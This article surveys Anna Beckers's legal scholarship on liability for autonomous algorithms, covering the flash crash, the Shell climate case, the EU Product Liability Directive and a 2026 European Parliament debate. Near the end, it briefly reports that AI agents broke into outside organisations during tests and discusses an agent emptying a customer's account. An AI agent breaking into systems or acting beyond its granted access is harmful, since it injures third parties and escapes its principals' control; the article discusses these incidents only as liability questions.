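### Crowds and the flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell very quickly in what became known as the flash crash. The US Department of Justice pursued one trader, Navinder Sarao, for spoofing (placing orders to mislead other traders rather than to complete them). Beckers and Teubner accept that his conduct helped to trigger the crash, but think most of the damage came from high-speed trading algorithms with similar programming, which reinforced one another's actions too quickly for people to intervene.

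Beckers and Teubner propose a fund for such cases, run by the financial market regulator. Producers and users of trading algorithms would pay a fairly small market access fee, based on their market share. After a large loss, the regulator could also demand contributions from the firms best able to solve the problem. It could order them to repair the damage and prevent another crash, for example by slowing down automated trading. In other settings, a regulator could even shut down a dangerous system. The model is the American Superfund, which handles the cleanup of polluted land as well as paying for it.

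Investors who lost money in a crash could claim from the fund only if the connected algorithms had broken a law or some other rule of conduct, since ordinary market volatility is not a legal wrong. This limit keeps the fund affordable, but it fits the example badly. Beckers and Teubner introduce the crash as a case in which each algorithm acts correctly and the damage comes from their interaction, so it is hard to see which breach would allow an investor to claim. Sarao's spoofing was a breach by a human, and they apply the idea of the crowd only to harm that algorithms cause without human involvement.

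A rule about the market as a whole, such as a duty not to run trading programs that together make prices collapse, might solve the problem, but regulators would have to write it first. Their power to order changes to trading systems may therefore be more useful than the compensation, at least in financial markets, where some investors often gain from a brief crash by buying at the low prices at which others sell.

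## The Maastricht chair and the debate over her AI proposals, 2022 to 2026

Beckers became an associate professor at Maastricht in 2022 and took up the chair in Private Law and Social Theory on 1 September 2023. In her inaugural lecture, she thanked the university for creating a "slightly unusual chair" and the dean, Jan Smits, for backing the idea of placing it in the private law department. Smits had disagreed with Beckers, arguing that shoppers could not yet hold retailers to their codes of conduct.

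Her largest current project, CHAINLAW ("Responsive Law for Global Value Chains"), began on the same day and runs until 31 August 2028. It has a Starting Grant from the European Research Council, the EU's funding body for basic research. A global value chain is the cross-border sequence of firms that produce and sell a good, usually led by one large company. Beckers wants to develop private law rules for these chains, and she hypothesizes that they need more than one kind of rule. People increasingly expect the lead firm to act on climate and sustainability, while fair trading within the chain depends more on competition and market practices, which no single firm controls.

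According to her Maastricht University profile, AI liability remains one of her three main fields of research, alongside value chains and the EU's role in transnational private law. The fields overlap a little. One of her doctoral researchers, Daria Kotova, studies the digitalisation of value chains, and in June 2025 Beckers co-organised an event on the divide between the digital and the industrial in value chain law.

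### Changing private law without a new code

While she was an associate professor, Beckers joined a debate about inequality. In *The Code of Capital* (2019), the legal scholar Katharina Pistor had argued that lawyers for the wealthy use contract, property and company law to turn assets into capital and protect them. Martijn Hesselink, another private law scholar, proposed as a remedy that EU citizens deliberate on a progressive code of private law and adopt it. In *A societal private law* (2022), Beckers found the proposal attractive but almost utopian, and thought it relied too heavily on the state.

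She argued that the existing rules can already serve either side. A private law institution, such as contract or tort, consists of legal rules and the stable social expectations they rest on, and in her view those expectations conflict. Each time a court decides a case, it strengthens one side, so a series of small decisions can bring about radical change.

Hesselink would restrict the contracts that people can make. Beckers answered with an anthropological study by Laura Knöpfel of mining companies in Colombia and the communities next to their mines. Read as contracts, the dealings between them could give the communities rights that a court would enforce. In tort, she pointed to the English decisions on parent companies, including *Vedanta*, and to *Begum v Maran* (2021), in which the widow of a Bangladeshi shipbreaking worker sued a British company involved in selling the ship. Beckers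 saw the case as a test of whether the duty of care could extend from corporate groups to supply chains. (The Court of Appeal decided only that the claim was arguable, which is some way short of compensation.)

Her third example was conflict of laws. Pistor and Hesselink distrust companies' freedom to choose the law and court that suit them. Beckers replied that the problem may be that only companies get to choose, and that the people they harm should have a choice too. The girl who lost two fingers in a supplier's factory could then choose German law if it treated her better than the law of the country where she worked.

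A code could change the rules for everyone at once, while a lawsuit mainly helps people who can find a lawyer and a receptive judge. Beckers accepted that access to legal resources is unequal and that legislation is sometimes necessary. She mentioned in a footnote the objection that judges have no democratic mandate to settle political conflicts. That objection deserves more discussion, since under her argument judges would do much political work.

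### The inaugural lecture and the Shell case

Beckers developed the argument in her inaugural lecture on 17 May 2024. She observed that private lawyers return to contract, property and tort whenever society is in crisis, but for different reasons. Legal economists ask what an institution costs. Critical scholars show how formally neutral rules support inequality. Karl Renner, for example, argued early in the twentieth century that property rules had barely changed between feudalism and capitalism, although their social function had changed completely. A more recent school wants to transform private law to serve goals such as sustainability.

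Beckers sympathises with this last group but doubts that society agrees on its goals. Even the idea of living within the planet's limits is contested, because critics see in it a partly neo-colonial view of whose planet it is. She borrows the Italian philosopher Roberto Esposito's idea that an institution is a continuing practice full of conflict rather than a fixed structure. Lawyers then have the "hard and often dry work" of identifying the conflicting demands inside a legal rule, setting out the options and taking a position.

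Her main example was *Milieudefensie v Shell*. In May 2021 the District Court in The Hague ordered Shell to reduce emissions by 45 per cent by 2030, compared with 2019. The order covered the group's own operations and, as a duty to make its best efforts, the emissions of its suppliers and customers. The court relied on article 6:162 of the Dutch Civil Code, the general rule on torts, which treats a breach of "proper social conduct" as wrongful. In Beckers's reading, the court used that phrase to deal with three conflicts:

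- **Who is responsible?** Almost everyone contributes to climate change, and both sides agreed that Shell could not solve it alone. The court singled out Shell because of its control and influence over emissions, drawing on international standards for business and on climate science.
- **Who is affected?** The court considered current and future residents of the Wadden Sea area in the north of the Netherlands. Beckers repeats a criticism by the legal scholar Phillip Paiement that it ignored the Dutch territories overseas, which face more imminent harm.
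- **What must Shell do?** The court left the company to write its own policies but required them to be effective. It ordered future action instead of damages, since no payment can repair the climate.

Six months after the lecture, on 12 November 2024, the Court of Appeal in The Hague set the order aside. It agreed that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions, but found that Shell was not about to breach that duty in its own operations, where it already planned substantial cuts. It also found no scientific consensus on the percentage by which a single oil company must reduce its customers' emissions, and doubted that an order would achieve much if Shell could comply by leaving some fuel sales to other companies. Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court in 2025.

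The appeal left Beckers's account of responsibility intact but overturned the remedy she had admired. The reversal also exposes a gap in her method. She can show a judge which conflicts a rule contains, but not how to resolve them, and the two courts took different positions on the same conflict over what Shell had to do. She praised the district court for relying on international consensus. The appeal judges also looked for a consensus, but found none on how much Shell had to cut its emissions.

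### Digital technology and personhood

The lecture contains only a few passages on digital technology, but one of them is in tension with the AI book. Beckers described the digital transformation as an open sphere, in which there seem to be no clear, settled expectations about the technology. Some people demand limits on the power of large technology companies, while others think data collection has outgrown even those companies. Yet the book's three liability regimes depend on socio-digital institutions, which are settled expectations about how algorithms behave.

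The German edition of the AI book partly resolves this problem by describing such expectations as "(temporarily)" stable. A court could then rely on what people expect from trading software today, and change its approach if those expectations change. But anyone who has to buy insurance or sign a long contract before the court decides would face uncertainty.

Beckers proposed to study how the uses that a technology encourages become social expectations. A chat window, for instance, encourages people to ask a program questions as they would ask a person. She thinks private law needs a language to describe technical objects as material things, and "possibly" to describe their subjectivity. She is more tentative here than in the book, where she and Teubner argue outright for limited legal personhood.

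Her next publication on personhood, "The Remains of the Corporation: A Future of Fragmented Corporate Personhood", was about companies. It appeared in March 2025 in *The Future of the Person*, a collection edited by Hans Micklitz and Giuseppe Vettori. Maastricht University's catalogue entry for the chapter does not mention AI.

### The German edition and ChatGPT

Suhrkamp, a leading German publisher of social theory, published the German edition of the AI book in 2024 and described it as a heavily revised and updated translation. It has 345 pages, compared with fewer than 200 in English, although paperback pages are smaller. The "crowds" in the English title became "swarms". In the preface, Beckers and Teubner stress that an algorithm should have the same legal status whether it makes a contract, performs one or causes harm outside any contract. Many lawyers treat these questions separately,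 which Beckers and Teubner consider a problem of equal treatment.

The clearest addition is generative AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about ten months after the English book appeared. The German edition refers to it from the first chapter and includes a worked case of about four pages on it, after cases on robo-advice, journalism, the flash crash and Google's autocomplete function.

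ChatGPT is a hard test for the scheme. Suppose a personnel manager asks it about a job applicant, it invents a criminal conviction, and the applicant loses the job. If the program was acting as the employer's assistant, the employer would have to pay under principal-agent liability. If the manager and the program had prepared the assessment together and nobody could separate their contributions, the applicant would normally have to claim from the producer first, under network liability. Who pays would therefore depend on how the manager used the program, which the applicant cannot see.

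### Two reviews

García-Micó, a lawyer at the University of Barcelona, reviewed the English edition in the *European Review of Private Law* in 2023. He praised it warmly and concluded that its rules strike a good balance between compensation, innovation and prevention. He did not test that balance on a case or estimate what the rules would cost, so his review is better evidence of how a specialist received the book than of whether the scheme would work.

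García-Micó called the scheme a "sectorial approach". Beckers and Teubner reject that label for their work, and their German preface distinguishes the three regimes from both sectoral liability and a single rule for all AI. The disagreement is mostly about terminology. García-Micó meant that different rules should apply to assistants, hybrids and interconnected algorithms, as the book proposes, while Beckers and Teubner use "sectoral" for separate rules on cars, medicine or finance.

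He also reported that Beckers and Teubner would ideally base the compensation fund on a worldwide agreement, but regard a European fund as more realistic and hope that its standards would spread to other countries. A European fund would still require EU legislation, whereas they think courts could introduce principal-agent liability on their own.

Carsten Ochs, a sociologist at the University of Kassel, reviewed the German edition in *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Ochs 2025). He found the book exciting and convincing, but thought its use of social theory selective and at times close to inconsistent. In the chapter on swarms, Beckers and Teubner follow Luhmann's systems theory and place networks of algorithms outside society, because the algorithms exchange data without communicating in Luhmann's sense. In the chapter on hybrids, they draw on actor-network theory, an approach associated with the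 French sociologist Bruno Latour, in which people and things act together and no firm line separates society from technology. The two theories contradict each other on whether technology lies outside society.

Beckers and Teubner give a possible answer in their preface. They write that algorithms are not actors by nature, and that social practice determines whether they become actors. On that view, technology starts outside society and people bring some of it in, for instance by working with a program as a partner. The position is coherent, though a follower of Latour would reject its starting point.

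Ochs thought that lawyers need not worry because the liability rules fit together anyway, and in clear cases they do. But if six programs in a newsroom exchange data and two editors occasionally step in, a court would have to decide whether this is a hybrid or a swarm, and so whether the injured person should turn to the producer or to an industry fund. The reasons for drawing that line differ between the theories, and a judge would need to know which reasons count.

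### The new Product Liability Directive

Since the English book appeared, the EU has adopted *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, which replaces rules from 1985. Member states must bring their laws into line by 9 December 2026, and the new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service from that day. The original text covered products from "after 9 December 2026", wording that also appears in the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products* (2024). Since the old directive covers only products from before 9 December, a product launched on that day would have fallen under neither directive. A correction in May 2026 changed the wording to "after 8 December".

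The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product, and its recitals expressly include AI systems, even if customers only use them online. They also state that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely, and the manufacturer can then try to prove otherwise. A contract cannot exclude this liability.

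These rules shrink the responsibility gap for physical injuries but do not remove it, because liability still requires a product to be less safe than people are entitled to expect. A manufacturer can also generally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of science and technology at the time. Beckers and Teubner wrote in the German edition that private law, including product liability, was unprepared for autonomous algorithms, but they were judging the law then in force, not the new directive.

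The directive and the three regimes mostly place liability on different people. A hospital that uses a diagnostic program is not liable under the directive merely for using it, but under principal-agent liability it would be liable for the program's mistakes. The directive and the regimes could coexist, because the directive leaves national contract law and other grounds of liability untouched.

The directive partly overlaps with the proposal for hybrids, because an injured person can claim the full amount from any one of several liable companies, which can then seek contributions from the others. Member states may also set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for cases where nobody is liable under the directive or every liable company is insolvent. These schemes resemble the proposed fund for crowds, but they are optional and limited to defective products.

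### The withdrawn directive and the October debate

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have helped people bring fault-based claims by giving them access to evidence about high-risk systems and by letting courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's output. It would not have closed the gap that concerns Beckers and Teubner, because a claimant would still have needed a person or company at fault, and in their hardest cases everyone was careful.

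The withdrawal came up again in the European Parliament on 22 October 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside organisations during tests. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal a big mistake, and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak asked for a liability act covering AI testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in its AI Act. A few days earlier, Jahangir (2026) noted in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, had insisted the Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents.

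Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, blamed the national governments. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) quotes him as saying that there was "a big reluctance by the Council" and no prospect of an early agreement. He added that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive already covered some aspects of liability. Brando Benifei, who had helped negotiate the AI Act for Parliament, pointed out that fines under the Act punish companies but do not compensate anyone.

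Van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. Beckers and Teubner, by contrast, start from the idea that an autonomous algorithm is more than a product, and that the person who delegates a task to it should be liable for what it does.

Their approach fits the summer's incidents fairly well. The Product Liability Directive compensates only human beings, so a company hacked by an agent cannot use it. Under principal-agent liability, a laboratory that gave an agent a task in a test would be the agent's principal, and the victim would not have to prove that the laboratory had been careless. Breaking into a computer system is also plainly wrongful, so a court would not face the difficulty of deciding whether an agent's conduct was wrongful or merely unlucky, as it would with a bad trade.

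### When an AI adviser loses money

The new directive does not cover the loss in Beckers and Teubner's robo-advice case. The harm it compensates includes death, injury, medically recognised psychological damage, damage to property other than the product itself, and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work. Lost wages count if they result from an injury, but a purely financial loss does not trigger liability.

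Suppose a retired teacher lets an investment firm's AI manage 80,000 euros, and it loses 30,000. She has no claim under the directive, even if the software was defective. But she has a contract with the firm, and EU financial rules make the firm responsible for checking that investments suit the client, even if it automates the check. If she asked for safe investments and the system bought speculative shares, she has a reasonable case under national law.

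Her position is much weaker if the firm chose, tested and supervised the system carefully but the system then made an unforeseeable mistake. German law generally does not hold a careful user liable when a machine malfunctions, and its tort law rarely covers purely financial loss. Principal-agent liability would close this remaining part of the gap if she could show that the system had acted wrongfully, not just that its decision had turned out badly.

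Beckers and Teubner's regime protects other people from the user's algorithm, so it would not help a customer who ran the AI adviser herself. In October 2026 JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give an AI agent their bank login will bear any losses, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reported. A customer whose own agent empties her account is the principal, so she would have to rely on her contract with the company that supplied the agent.
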